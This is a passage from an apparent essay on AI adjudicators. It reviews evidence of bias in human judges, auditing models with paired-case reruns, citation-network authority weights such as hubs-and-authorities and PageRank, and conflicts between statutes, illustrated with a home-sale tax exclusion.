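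Glöckner also shows that a judge unaffected by fatigue could produce a similar graph. Rulings in a prisoner's favour took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for the others. If a judge avoids starting cases that look too long to finish before the break, then with five minutes left, only 12% of the cases that will end in the prisoner's favour would still fit, compared with 46% of the rest. Refusals therefore fill the last places in a session, and the judge leaves the longer cases until after the meal. In Glöckner's simulation, this planning alone produced a drop in favourable rulings about as large as the real one, but it requires the judge to guess how long the next case will take. Without that foresight, the simulated drop was only about 15%, and it arose partly because Danziger and colleagues had excluded the last 5% of cases in each session.

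*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) suggests a smaller effect in the same parole system. Across 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008, including the last cases in each session, the chance of parole fell from 60% to around 30% as a session went on. The decline persisted among prisoners with lawyers and among those without, and the researchers found little sign that judges' planning was the main cause. Two of the four researchers also worked on the 2011 study, so confirmation from an independent team would be welcome. The order of cases probably did influence these judges, but by less than the fall to nearly zero in the 2011 study suggests.

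### Feelings, politics and Wikipedia

Judges' oaths require them to put aside their feelings about the parties, but experiments in *Heart Versus Head* (Rachlinski, 2015) suggest that they can't. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviews a wide range of experiments and field studies and concludes that several factors outside the law influence judges.

Politics may influence judges less than these findings suggest. *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?* reports an experiment with 253 sitting judges who, like 800 members of the public, disagreed sharply about climate change and the legalisation of marijuana. In one scenario, a police officer told an anti-abortion family planning centre that a job applicant belonged to a pro-choice group. Tipping the Scales' *Those Ugly Debt Per Job Numbers* reports that judges with different outlooks largely agreed on how to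 decide cases that divided the public. Practising lawyers did almost as well, while law students were nearly as biased as the public. Legal experience may therefore protect judges' decisions from their politics better than from sympathy for a defendant.

Judges also leave out sources. In *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022), researchers had law students write Wikipedia articles about decided cases and published a random selection. Judges then cited the cases with published articles more often and described them in language similar to the students'. If a judge cites a case but not the article that shaped her view of it, her list of sources is incomplete. An AI adjudicator can do better, because its retrieval log would include the article.

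### The double-standard argument

If human judges omit so much, critics who reject AI adjudicators as opaque may be applying a double standard. Winter (2022) makes this case in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, using human judges as the benchmark. He argues that an explanation can provide a basis for appeal without revealing the mental process behind the decision. People also rationalise, so the real reasons for a decision may remain unknown, which can reduce a party's chances on appeal. Many laypeople can't fully understand a judgment either. Winter concludes that human judging is also a black box, and that AI only has to be better than human judges, not perfect.

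The benchmark is lower still where judges give no reasons. Katz and Zamir note in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons, or without any. In the Israeli parole cases, written verdicts averaged about 90 words when the prisoner won and 47 when he lost.

The experiments support Winter's claim that human reasons are incomplete, and no court has ever disclosed every influence on its rulings. It may still be reasonable to require more disclosure from a machine than from a judge, because human judges work among other safeguards, an undisclosed factor may do more harm in a machine, and a machine may be easier to test.

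### Appeal courts and panels

A judge who knows that a higher court will read her reasons needs arguments that will hold up there, which rules out some decisions. On a panel, judges with different leanings must agree on a text, and a dissenter can publish an objection. People who accept a human ruling do so partly because they trust these checks.

They work less well against undisclosed factors. An appeal court can identify a bad argument, but it has little chance of noticing when a good argument supports a result that the defendant's biography produced. Appeal judges also have leanings of their own. *Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2024) found that, in US federal appeals that set precedents, panels of Democratic judges were 6.9 percentage points more likely to reverse Republican trial judges than Democratic ones. Republican panels were 3.6 points less likely to reverse fellow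 Republicans. *Is Justice Really Blind?* (Sen, 2015) found that appeal courts consistently overturn Black federal judges more often than white judges with similar experience, education and professional ratings. The criminologists and social workers who sat on the boards with the Israeli judges also missed the pattern.

The law can also allow appeals against a machine's ruling, so the right of appeal doesn't by itself distinguish human judges from machines. Panels do distinguish them, because three judges bring different experiences to a case, while three copies of one model share the same tendencies and are likely to agree for the same bad reason.

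### One tendency in every case

Suppose 200 judges each decide 500 deposit claims a year, and one of them favours parties with lawyers strongly enough to change one result in 20. That judge gets 25 cases wrong. If a single model with the same tendency decides all 100,000 claims, it gets 5,000 wrong. A litigant can't hope for a different judge next time, and lawyers who discover the tendency can exploit it in every court that uses the model.

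But human errors don't always cancel out, and two hundred judges who share a bias do about as much damage as one model with that bias. Every judge in the Danziger sample was more likely to favour the prisoner early in a session than late. Winter describes another shared error, in which US judges deciding bail give the current charge too much weight. They treat high-risk defendants as low-risk when the charge is minor, and low-risk defendants as high-risk when it is serious. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this "current offense bias".

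Repetition also makes a model's tendency easier to find and correct. The developer can change the model once for all courts, whereas a training course may affect each judge differently. But somebody has to look for the problem, and the number of people affected justifies looking harder than courts do with an individual judge.

### Rerunning the case

Spamann and Klöhn needed up to 29 hours of federal judges' time to compare four versions of one appeal. Each judge could decide only one version, because a judge who had read two would have noticed the difference. Their experiment therefore shows that the defendant's biography influenced the judges as a group, but not which judges were influenced. A real defendant who lost could not use it to prove that his own judge would have decided otherwise.

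An auditor can submit both versions of the actual case to a model hundreds of times, as long as each run starts without any memory of the others. Posner and Saran (2025) have already put the war-crimes appeal to a language model in *Judge AI*. A rerun is informative only if the court has kept the exact version of the model, its instructions and the passages it retrieved, so the court needs to arrange this before the first ruling.

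Winter expects direct discrimination to be easier to prove against an algorithm than against a judge because the algorithm's inputs are explicit. That holds for the program he discusses, which predicts from a fixed list of facts about each defendant. A language model processes the whole file, including names, letterheads and phrasing, and no list shows which of these influenced the ruling. Proving discrimination therefore requires paired-case tests.

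The ease of rerunning a model is a better reply to the double-standard argument than any claim that human reasons are more honest. Courts can't test their judges this way, and it is reasonable to ask more of a system when the extra check takes little effort and may protect thousands of people. A court can demand that someone run the tests and publish the results, but it shouldn't insist on a perfect score. If a letterhead changes a model's results by two percentage points, and the alternative is a judge whom nobody has tested, the model may still be the fairer choice.

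### Transparency of options

Winter argues that AI can also provide "transparency of options", a kind of openness that human courts lack. To evaluate a court, he says, citizens need to know which alternatives were available, as well as what it decided and how.

His example is a bail algorithm by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained it on data from 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to predict who would miss a court date or be arrested again after release. In simulations, using the algorithm could reduce such failures by up to 24.7% with as many people jailed as under the judges, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Another setting would have kept the crime rate the same while sending 40.8% fewer African Americans and 44.6% fewer Hispanics to jail. Policymakers can compare these options and choose,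 while a judge who grants or refuses bail doesn't reveal what effects a slightly stricter policy would have had.

Winter thinks these trade-offs may matter even more to a democracy than explanations of individual judgments. That may be true for voters and legislators, but a defendant in jail wants to know why he is there, and he can't learn that from a table of citywide detention rates. The method also needs an outcome that someone can measure later, such as a missed court date. There is no comparable measure of whether €400 or €900 was the right compensation for a broken heating system. A court could still publish how often an AI adjudicator would rule for tenants under different instructions, and let the legislature object.

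### Departures that may be good judgment

The experiments count a ruling as worse when it departs from the law or responds to the defendant as a person, but not everyone accepts that standard. The comparison between federal judges and ChatGPT reveals either the judges' "manifest fallibility" or their "superior wisdom", according to a Washington Post column excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

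The case for wisdom is strongest where the law does not settle the answer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how several possible rules can fit the precedents equally well, and how a judge then chooses between them by considering justice, equity, policy or principle. Caputo writes that how far these considerations influence or overwhelm precedent is "hotly debated and difficult to determine". A weak precedent in a war-crimes appeal leaves plenty of room for them. An experienced judge may also have learned that a rule can produce a cruel result in an unforeseen case, which would help explain why students followed the precedent and judges didn't.

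This is a better defence of the judges' decisions than of the reasons they gave. A judge who believes that a defendant's character should count can say so in writing, and an appeal court can accept or reject the argument. The federal judges in the war-crimes appeal wrote about precedent and policy instead, so a reviewing court would have had no argument about character to assess.

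## Ranking legal sources by weight

Judges seldom say how much each authority in a ruling counted. Search software has to rank its results, usually by giving each source a number called the authority weight. An AI adjudicator can print this number beside the citation. Developers derive it from the links between decisions, the rank of the court, or both.

*Case law retrieval* (Locke and Zuccon, 2022) reports that the standard commercial legal search systems score documents by features such as the court, the user's jurisdiction, citations and records of past searches. The companies that run these systems publish little about how they combine the features, so a court that wants to disclose its weights needs a method it can describe in full.

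### Hubs and authorities

The simplest weight is the number of later decisions that cite a case. This treats all citations alike, so a citation in a landmark decision adds no more than one in an obscure decision. *The authority of Supreme Court precedent* (Fowler and Jeon, 2008) uses a subtler method that Jon Kleinberg had developed for web pages. It works on the citation network, which consists of the decisions and the links from each decision to those it cites.

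Each case gets two scores. Its authority score is high if good hubs cite it, and its hub score is high if it cites good authorities. Let xᵢ be the authority score of case i and yᵢ its hub score, and let aᵢⱼ be 1 if case i cites case j and 0 if it doesn't. For a network of n cases, the two update formulas are:

- authority: xᵢ ∝ a₁ᵢy₁ + a₂ᵢy₂ + … + aₙᵢyₙ, the sum of the hub scores of the cases that cite case i
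- hub: yᵢ ∝ aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ, the sum of the authority scores of the cases that case i cites

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each formula depends on the other, so the computer starts with equal scores and applies the formulas in turn until the scores settle. After each round it rescales the scores so that their squares add up to 1, which stops them from growing without limit.

Fowler and Jeon illustrate the network with five US Supreme Court decisions on abortion. In their diagram, every case cites all the earlier ones. If every authority score starts at 1, a case's first hub score is the number of cases it cites, from 0 for Roe to 4 for Casey. A case's authority score is then the sum of the hub scores of the cases that cite it. Roe gets 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, Akron gets 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, Thornburgh gets 3 + 4 = 7 and Webster gets 4. Casey gets 0 because none of the others cites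 it.

| Case | Cases it cites | Cases that cite it | Authority after one round | Same, rescaled | Final authority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe v. Wade (1973) | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Akron v. Akron Center for Reproductive Health (1983) | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Thornburgh v. American College (1986) | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Webster v. Reproductive Health Services (1989) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
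| Planned Parenthood v. Casey (1992) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

One round already gives the final order, and a second brings every score to within 0.01 of its final value.

Casey comes last only because it is the newest of the five. When Fowler and Jeon calculated scores over the Court's whole citation network up to 2002, Casey tied with Webster at 0.005, while Roe scored 0.058. Casey and Webster tied even though twelve later opinions had cited Casey and only six had cited Webster, because the opinions citing Webster were more important on average. The set of cases included in the network can also change the order. Thornburgh ranks slightly above Akron in a network of 92 abortion decisions but slightly below it in the full network.

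In June 2022, Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the Supreme Court, "We hold that Roe and Casey must be overruled," as quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The ruling doesn't change the links among the five cases, so Roe still ranks first. If a developer adds Dobbs as a sixth case that cites only Roe and Casey, Roe's first-round score rises from 10 to 12 and Casey's from 0 to 2. A system that ranked cases by links alone would therefore recommend Roe more strongly because the Court had overruled it. The system needs a separate record of whether each source is still in force.

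### How well the scores match expert opinion

Fowler and Jeon's full network contains 30,288 majority opinions and 220,500 citations. They compared its authority scores with lists of important cases from the Oxford Guide to Supreme Court Decisions, Congressional Quarterly's guide to the Court and the Legal Information Institute's collection. The ten highest-scoring cases each appear on at least one list. According to their statistical model, a case at the 95th percentile of authority was 123 times more likely to count as important than a case at the 5th.

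The scores also predicted one of the experts' later choices. Using only decisions from before 1979, the method placed Speiser v. Randall, a 1958 free-speech case, among the top ten. Congressional Quarterly left the case out of its 1979 edition but had added it by 1997. In a companion study, *Network Analysis and the Law*, Fowler, Johnson and colleagues (2007) found that network scores correlated strongly with how often state courts, federal appeals courts and the Supreme Court later cited a case.

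This is good evidence that the scores identify famous and frequently cited decisions, which isn't quite what a court needs. All ten of the top cases concern freedom of speech, religion or association. Brown v. Board of Education, which ended the legal segregation of schools, scores 0.07, while the top case, Cantwell v. Connecticut, scores 0.19. The formulas probably favour fields whose opinions cite each other heavily, because hubs and authorities in such a field keep raising each other's scores. A builder who wants to rank decisions on housing deposits should calculate the scores within housing law.

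The method also doesn't suit every kind of citation. *Unbiased evaluation of ranking metrics reveals consistent performance* (2020) found that authority scores performed far worse than other measures at identifying important scientific papers and patents, possibly because the method gives a lot of credit to citations from works with long reference lists, even if hardly anyone cites those works. Such credit may be reasonable for a judgment that reviews the precedents carefully, but less so for a scientific review article that few people read.

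### PageRank

PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages, needs only one score per case. *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion* (2026) applies it to US court decisions and describes a case as central if other central cases cite it. The algorithm divides each case's score equally among the cases it cites, adds the same small amount to every case's score, and repeats these steps until the scores settle.

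A long list of citations therefore dilutes each one. In the abortion network, Akron's whole score goes to Roe, while a quarter of Casey's score goes to each of the four earlier cases. If every case starts with a score of 1 and the small equal share is left out, the first round gives Roe 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, and Akron about 1.08. The order is the same as before, but Roe now has nearly twice Akron's score instead of a ninth more. The size of the gap matters when a system adds this score to other scores.

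### A weighted sum with adjustable weights

Ho, Colby and Fisher (2025), in *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a prototype for disputes about fair use, the US rule that allows some copying of copyrighted work without permission. Its library holds 209 cases from 51 courts. The software ranks each opinion by a weighted sum:

score = (text weight × text similarity) + (citation weight × citation rank) + (court weight × court rank)

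Text similarity measures how closely the opinion's wording matches the user's description of the dispute. The citation rank is the opinion's PageRank. The court rank comes from running PageRank on the courts, with links that follow the route of appeals. The software rescales each number so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1. The user sets the weights, which must add up to 1.

Much depends on the weight given to each source. Suppose source A is a lower court decision that excused a late deposit list in a case involving a stained carpet, and source B is a binding appeal decision, on less similar facts, that the deadline has no exceptions.

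| | Text similarity | Citation rank | Court rank | Score with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Score with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Source B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The first set of weights ranks the decision that excused the landlord above the decision the court has to follow, and the second set reverses that order. If the citation and court weights stay equal to each other, A ranks higher when the text weight is above 0.7 and B ranks higher when it is below. Both sets might look reasonable to someone choosing weights in advance.

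Ho and colleagues compared two settings on copyright complaints that no court had resolved. When the software ranked opinions by text alone, those it retrieved had an average text similarity of 0.753 and an average PageRank of 0.026. When it weighted text and authority equally, similarity fell to 0.521 and PageRank rose to 0.213. The formula almost guarantees this result, since adding authority to a ranking brings up more authoritative opinions. Ho and colleagues had not yet tested whether the legal analysis improved, and they acknowledge that less similar cases might make it worse.

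The very low average PageRank in the text-only results also reflects how the citation rank is rescaled. A few landmark Supreme Court decisions have far higher PageRank values than everything else in the library, so most other opinions end up near 0 on the rescaled range. The citation weight therefore does little to distinguish one ordinary appeal decision from another.

### New decisions

According to Ho and colleagues, most legal scholars consider the Supreme Court's fair-use decision in Warhol v. Goldsmith (2023) highly significant. It ranks low in their citation network because later courts have had little time to cite it. Fowler and Jeon found that important Supreme Court cases took an average of 25.5 years to reach their highest authority score.

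A developer can adjust citation rankings for age. Mariani, Medo and Lafond (2017), in *Early identification of important patents through network centrality*, tested an age-normalised version of PageRank on US patents issued between 1926 and 2010. It identified historically significant patents sooner than ordinary PageRank or citation counts did. A similar adjustment would probably help Warhol, but no adjustment can use citations that don't exist yet, and a new Supreme Court ruling binds lower courts from the day it is issued, when it has no citations.

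### Fixed tiers for courts and legislation

A builder can avoid this delay by ranking sources by the court or legislature that issued them. Pang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Legal-R1*, do this for Chinese criminal cases. Decisions of high people's courts get an authority score of 1.1, those of intermediate courts 1.05, and those of primary courts and other local tribunals 1.0. The system then calculates a base score:

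base score = α × relevance + (1 − α) × court authority

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to relevance. Pang and colleagues call the tiers "a lightweight prior rather than a hard filter", because a lower court's decision can still rank first if it is more relevant.

Anyone can understand and check these tiers, and a new decision gets its full score at once. But the three numbers don't show how much a court's rank affects the result. Suppose α is 0.5. If the system uses the tiers unchanged, a high court's decision gets 0.05 more for rank than a primary court's, and the primary court's decision still comes out ahead if its relevance score is more than 0.1 higher. If the system rescales the tiers to run from 0 to 1, the difference becomes 0.5, and the primary court's decision can never come out ahead on a relevance scale that also runs from 0 to 1. Pang and colleagues describe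 the court score in the formula as normalised, so a reader who saw only the published tiers would misjudge their effect without knowing how the score is calculated. The tiers also can't separate cases within a level, and about 93% of the 53,277 cases in the library are in the lowest level.

The system then subtracts a penalty from the score of any case whose sentence is about as severe as that of a case it has already selected. This gives the model a range of outcomes to compare. It also means a case can drop out for a reason unrelated to its authority or relevance, so a list of weights should include the penalty.

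Legislation has tiers too. *LexPath* (2026) labels legal provisions from 0 (the constitution) and 1 (primary statutes) down to 6 (miscellaneous documents), and uses the labels to train its search model to distinguish similar provisions that differ in authority. It describes this order as "a modeling approximation". Judicial interpretations, which are general rules that courts issue on how to apply a law, rank at level 5, below local government rules. *Legal-R1* stores judicial interpretations in the same collection as statutes. A lawyer might defend either choice, but a reader of the rankings would need to know which one the builder made.

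### Filters before ranking

A weighted sum lets one quality compensate for another, so a very similar text can outrank a binding precedent, and a famous case can outrank a valid one. Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, proposes applying strict filters first. A source passes only if:

- it applies in the relevant jurisdiction
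- it was in effect at the relevant time
- no later law or decision has superseded or invalidated it
- it belongs to a sufficiently authoritative class of sources

The software ranks only the sources that pass. If none do, or if the highest-ranked authorities seriously conflict, it should report that it lacks a sufficient basis for an answer. Sarker, an independent researcher, has tested parts of the wider framework on synthetic data but not in a working institution.

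Filters fit the way courts treat authority better than weights do. PageRank and court tiers give a decision the same number for every court, although a decision that binds one court may be only persuasive in another. A builder can instead mark each source as binding or persuasive for the court hearing the case, list the binding sources first, and use weights only to order the sources within each group. Source B would then come first in the deposit case, whatever the weights.

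With a strict filter, a database error can remove the controlling authority without any sign in the results. The filter may also discard a decision that a later court overruled only in part, even though the relevant part is still valid. Sarker's filter checks whether a source was in effect on the date of the ruling, but a dispute often depends on the law in force when the events took place. If the legislature changed the deposit deadline after the tenancy ended, the filter could discard the version of the statute that governs the case. The system should therefore list each source it excluded and why.

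### Citation frequency and legal authority

Hitt, in *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy* (2016), objects that frequent citation shows that a precedent is well known, not that judges defer to it. His best example is Farmer v. Brennan, in which the Supreme Court set out a test for when prison officials are liable for violence between inmates. Federal district courts have followed it nearly 10,000 times, but the Supreme Court has cited it in only three opinions, compared with an average of 10.7 for its precedents from 1946 to 2010. A system that ranked cases by Supreme Court citations would place this widely followed precedent well below average.

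Hitt compared two top-ten lists of precedents for that period. One ranks them by citations in Supreme Court opinions, and the other by how often courts at all three federal levels had followed them. The lists share no cases. The first consists mostly of famous constitutional decisions, and the second of decisions that give lower courts clear rules or tests.

He then chose 146 decisions that should score badly on any measure of legal influence. In each, a majority of justices voted for the outcome, but a majority also rejected each argument for it. In National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer, for example, two justices accepted one argument and three accepted another, outvoting the other four. Lower courts struggle with these precedents because no single line of reasoning won a majority. After controlling for factors such as age and subject, Hitt found that Supreme Court opinions cited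 these decisions more often than other decisions, but courts at every level followed them less.

More elaborate network scores may not solve this problem. In Hitt's data, authority scores and similar measures were statistically indistinguishable from a simple citation count. But *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion* found that the average PageRank of a judge's opinions predicted promotion, while the total number of citations to them did not. Neither result concerns whether a court must follow a precedent.

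Other legal systems raise the same difficulty. Locke and Zuccon cite research showing that many of the most-cited Dutch cases deal with court procedure rather than people's rights. Koniaris, Anagnostopoulos and Vassiliou (2015), in *Network Analysis in the Legal Domain*, describe a Canadian study in which citation counts and PageRank predicted how often people would view a case on a legal website, but views measure interest. In continental systems, links between cases may also be the wrong ones to count. *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (2026), which covers 100 million Ukrainian court decisions, notes that decisions there mainly cite legislation rather than each other. Koniaris and colleagues mapped nearly a million links between European Union legal documents and found that only about 55% are plain citations. Another 23.5% connect a document to the law that authorises it.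 Such a link is better evidence of legal authority than a citation is, because a regulation without a valid legal basis has no force.

### Popularity in the tests

Developers often test legal search software by removing the citations from a judgment and checking whether the software finds the cited cases. Software can do better on this test by favoring frequently cited cases, because they are more likely to be cited again. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes a system for such a test on Canadian Federal Court cases. It uses three "authority" features, all based on how often courts have cited a case. These features are sensible for the test, but a litigant who saw the word "authority" on a screen would probably think it meant legal rank.

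Liu, Liu and Tan (2026), in *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law*, measured how much a case's popularity helps software find the cases cited in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. A keyword search placed 62% of the cited cases in its first 1,000 results. Ranking by number of citations alone, which ignores the facts of the dispute, placed 39% there. Combining the two raised the share to 71%, so a developer can considerably improve a test score by favouring popular cases. Adding the words that earlier judgments had used to describe each case worked better, at 80%.

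Liu and colleagues also found that tests can credit software for using information from after the dispute. When they allowed descriptions from judgments of any date, about 15% of the improvement over keyword search came from citations that were not known to predate the dispute. Published weights also depend on the date, since a case's citation rank may change between March and October even if nobody changes a setting. Locke and Zuccon point out that the constant addition of cases can make legal searches impossible to reproduce. A court that wants auditors to be able to rerun a ruling has to save the scores as they stood on the day of the ruling.

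### Citations that criticise

A judge may cite a case to follow it, to explain why it doesn't apply, or to reject it. Fowler and Jeon counted all these citations equally. They argue that any citation shows the judge considered the case relevant, and give the example of Plessy v. Ferguson, the 1896 decision that upheld racial segregation. The Supreme Court later overruled both Plessy and Crain v. United States, an obscure decision from the same year, but Plessy is plainly more important.

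This argument is fair for studying the history of the Court, but an AI adjudicator must identify which cases it may rely on. Fowler and Jeon found that precedents the Court later reversed tend to have higher authority scores than other decisions. Hitt suspects that negative citations are partly responsible. When he counted only the times that federal courts, at all levels combined, had followed a precedent, reversed precedents scored no higher than others.

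Hitt could separate the citations because Shepard's Citations, a commercial index, labels how each opinion treats the cases it cites, with terms such as "followed", "distinguished" and "overruled". A builder with access to such an index can count only positive citations, or subtract a penalty for negative ones as Sarker's ranking formula does. Sorting citations with a language model is less reliable. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models have particular trouble with cases that another court has distinguished or criticised. Several models wrongly rejected valid citations of this kind, so an automatic penalty could lower the ranking of a precedent that a court was right to use.

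### Who chooses the weights

Ho and colleagues let the user set the weights because the best setting may depend on the dispute. A legal expert might give more weight to court rank and citations in an area with many appeals, and to similar wording in an unusual case. This flexibility suits a researcher, who can try several settings and read the results. In a court, however, two clerks could retrieve different authorities for the same dispute, and a clerk who favoured one side could adjust the weights until a helpful case came first.

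A developer could instead have software learn the weights from past judgments. This removes the clerk's discretion, but the software would learn to retrieve what judges have tended to cite and would reproduce their preference for well-known cases. Software that learned from records of past searches would similarly rank a case higher because lawyers had clicked on it, which would be hard to justify to a litigant as a reason to give the case more weight.

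Someone therefore has to choose the weights and defend the choice. Sarker calls the weights that balance an AI system's benefits against its harms "governance decisions, not hidden model parameters", and says accountable authorities should approve and periodically review them. The same reasoning applies to the weights given to legal sources. A court could fix them before it hears any case, publish them with the name of whoever approved them, and record every departure from them.

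A litigant can't tell from the published weights alone whether they affected the ranking. The court could also report how much the weights would have to change to alter the order. In the deposit example, it would report that the decision excusing the landlord ranks first only if text similarity counts for more than 70% of the score. The landlord's lawyer could then argue about how much text similarity should count, which is easier than arguing about a score of 0.67.

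### Search scores and influence on the ruling

A published weight describes how the search software ranked a source, but a separate model usually writes the ruling. In the fair-use prototype, the weights select the cases, and a language model then analyses how they bear on each part of the fair-use test. In *Legal-R1*, one component plans the searches, another retrieves and summarises the cases, and a third writes the answer from the collected material without using the ranking formula.

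A source's score does not show how much that source influenced the ruling. Suppose the software passes the ten highest-ranked passages to the model, and two contradictory decisions, A and B, are among them under either set of weights. Changing the weights raises B's score from 0.67 to 0.81, but the model still receives both texts, perhaps in a different order, and may write the same ruling. If the software passes on only the highest-ranked passage, the weights determine which of the two decisions the model receives, and their effect on the ruling could be very large.

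A source with no weight can also influence a ruling. A language model may have learned about a famous case during training and apply its rule even if the search never retrieved the case. Adding the weights to the model's instructions wouldn't guarantee that the model follows them.

Results from *Legal-R1* suggest that the effect of ranking on the final answer is hard to predict. Pang and colleagues compared versions of the system with and without reranking, the step that includes the court tiers. Reranking raised the average score on two Chinese legal benchmarks from 59.55 to 60.28 with their trained search planner, but lowered it from 55.91 to 54.67 with the untrained model. Reranking involves more than the tiers, so these figures don't isolate the effect of court rank. An average over thousands of questions also doesn't show how a particular source affected a particular case.

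An auditor would need a paired-case test to tell whether source B influenced the ruling. A court that prints authority weights should therefore label them as search scores. It should also state the cut-off that determined which sources the model received, because a litigant whose best precedent ranked below it needs to know that the model never received that precedent.

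## Finding and resolving conflicts between statutes

Ranking can put binding authorities ahead of persuasive ones, but it doesn't help a court that is bound by two provisions and can't follow both. A statutory conflict exists when two provisions, or two readings of one text, require different outcomes on the same facts. An AI adjudicator that is meant to disclose inconsistencies in the law has to detect these conflicts, and someone has to decide which provision or reading prevails.

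### Four kinds of inconsistency

Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, take a classification from Donelson's *Legal Inconsistencies* (2019), which distinguishes inconsistencies:

- between laws that nobody can reconcile
- between laws that a reader can reconcile
- between the justifications of different laws
- between a law's justification and its execution

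Marks, in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, gives an example of two tax provisions that a reader can reconcile. One requires a payment of $10 and the other requires $20. A court can treat the first as a minimum, so a payment of $20 satisfies both. If each required an exact amount, nobody could obey both.

Laws can have conflicting justifications even when people can obey them all. A legislature might set a strict deadline for returning deposits because it thinks tenants need protection, and leave rents unregulated because it thinks tenants can look after themselves. A court can apply both laws without choosing between these ideas.

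In the 2017 US tax reform, one provision made part of another impossible to use. According to Lawsky (2024), in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, Congress created a tax credit partly to replace the personal exemption, a fixed deduction. In some circumstances, the credit was available only if a person earned less than the "exemption amount", which another section defined. But Congress also set that amount to $0 for the same years, 2018 to 2025, so nobody could meet the condition. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, corrected the mistake. Lawsky argues that simple tests on a coded version of the bill would have revealed the mistake before the bill passed.

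Vague terms are different from conflicts. Lawsky notes that tax statutes intentionally leave terms such as "gift" open, and that a program can ask its user to supply the amount. Legislatures also deliberately leave judges to decide what compensation is "reasonable" for a broken heating system. A system that reported every such term as a conflict would make the real conflicts hard to find.

### Three conflict rules

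Courts use conflict rules to choose between clashing provisions. The higher-ranking provision prevails over the lower, the later over the earlier, and the more specific over the more general. Rank can therefore decide which text applies, whereas search software that uses court rank or other forms of rank as weights only adjusts a score.

A system can apply the rules about rank and date using data it already stores. Specificity is harder to compute. A rule for student tenancies is more specific than a rule for all tenancies, because it covers some of the same cases and no others. But if one rule covers student tenancies and another covers rents below €500 a month, a student who pays €450 falls under both, and neither rule is more specific.

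Rules can also conflict. Suppose the 30-day deadline in the deposit case comes from a 2018 statute for all landlords, and a 2005 statute gives landlords of student housing 45 days. The tenant is a student, and the landlord sent his list on day 41. Both rules are statutes, so rank doesn't determine which one applies. If the later statute prevails, the landlord was 11 days late and must repay the €1,200. If the more specific statute prevails, he was on time and can argue about the carpet.

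Many courts presume that a new general law leaves an older special one in force, which would favour the landlord. But they drop the presumption if the legislature clearly wanted a single deadline for everyone, and finding that out may require reading debates and committee reports. A system that always applied the more specific provision would not check what the legislature wanted.

In 1950, the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn attacked rules of interpretation more broadly by listing 28 pairs of rules with opposite effects. Sinclair (2006), in *Only a Sith Thinks Like That*, reports that theorists widely considered the attack devastating. If Llewellyn was even partly right, a language model can often find a respectable rule to support either result. An AI adjudicator that relies on a conflict rule should therefore also disclose any rule that supports the opposite result.

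### A couple who sell their home early

Section 121 of the US tax code, as published in govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, lets a single person who sells their main home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their taxable income. The seller must have owned and lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale.

A married couple who file a joint tax return can exclude up to $500,000. At least one spouse must have owned the home for two years, both must have lived there for two years, and neither may have used the exclusion for another sale in the past two years. A couple who don't meet these conditions get the sum of the limits each spouse would have had if unmarried.

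Subsection (c) gives a reduced limit to people who sell early because of a new job, ill health or certain unforeseen circumstances. The limit is proportional to the time they have completed, so a single person who sells after one year instead of two gets half, or $125,000. The provision is less clear for couples because it reduces the limit under paragraph (1) or (2) of subsection (b), "whichever is applicable", and paragraph (2) contains both the $500,000 limit and the sum of separate limits.

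*Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages* (Lawsky, 2026) cites this statute as one that requires inconsistent outcomes for the same facts. For example, a husband has owned and lived in his house since 1996. He marries on 15 January 1999, and his wife moves in. On 15 January 2000 he sells the house because her place of work has changed. He meets the two-year requirements, but she has lived there for only one year.

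On the separate-limits reading, the husband gets his full $250,000 and the wife gets half of hers, so the couple can exclude $375,000. On the joint-limit reading, subsection (c) reduces the couple's $500,000 once. The result then depends on whose time counts, which the statute leaves open:

| Time that counts for the couple | Share of two years | Limit on the joint reading |
|---|---|---|
| The shorter period (the wife's) | 1/2 | $250,000 |
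| The average of the two periods | 3/4 | $375,000 |
| The longer period (the husband's, capped at two years) | 1 | $500,000 |

Yadamsuren and colleagues describe the conflict as $500,000 against $375,000, which is correct only if the longer period counts. In their test of the same facts, their program uses the shorter period and reports $375,000 against $250,000. A disclosure that gave only one of these pairs would hide the fact that a period had to be chosen as well as an amount.

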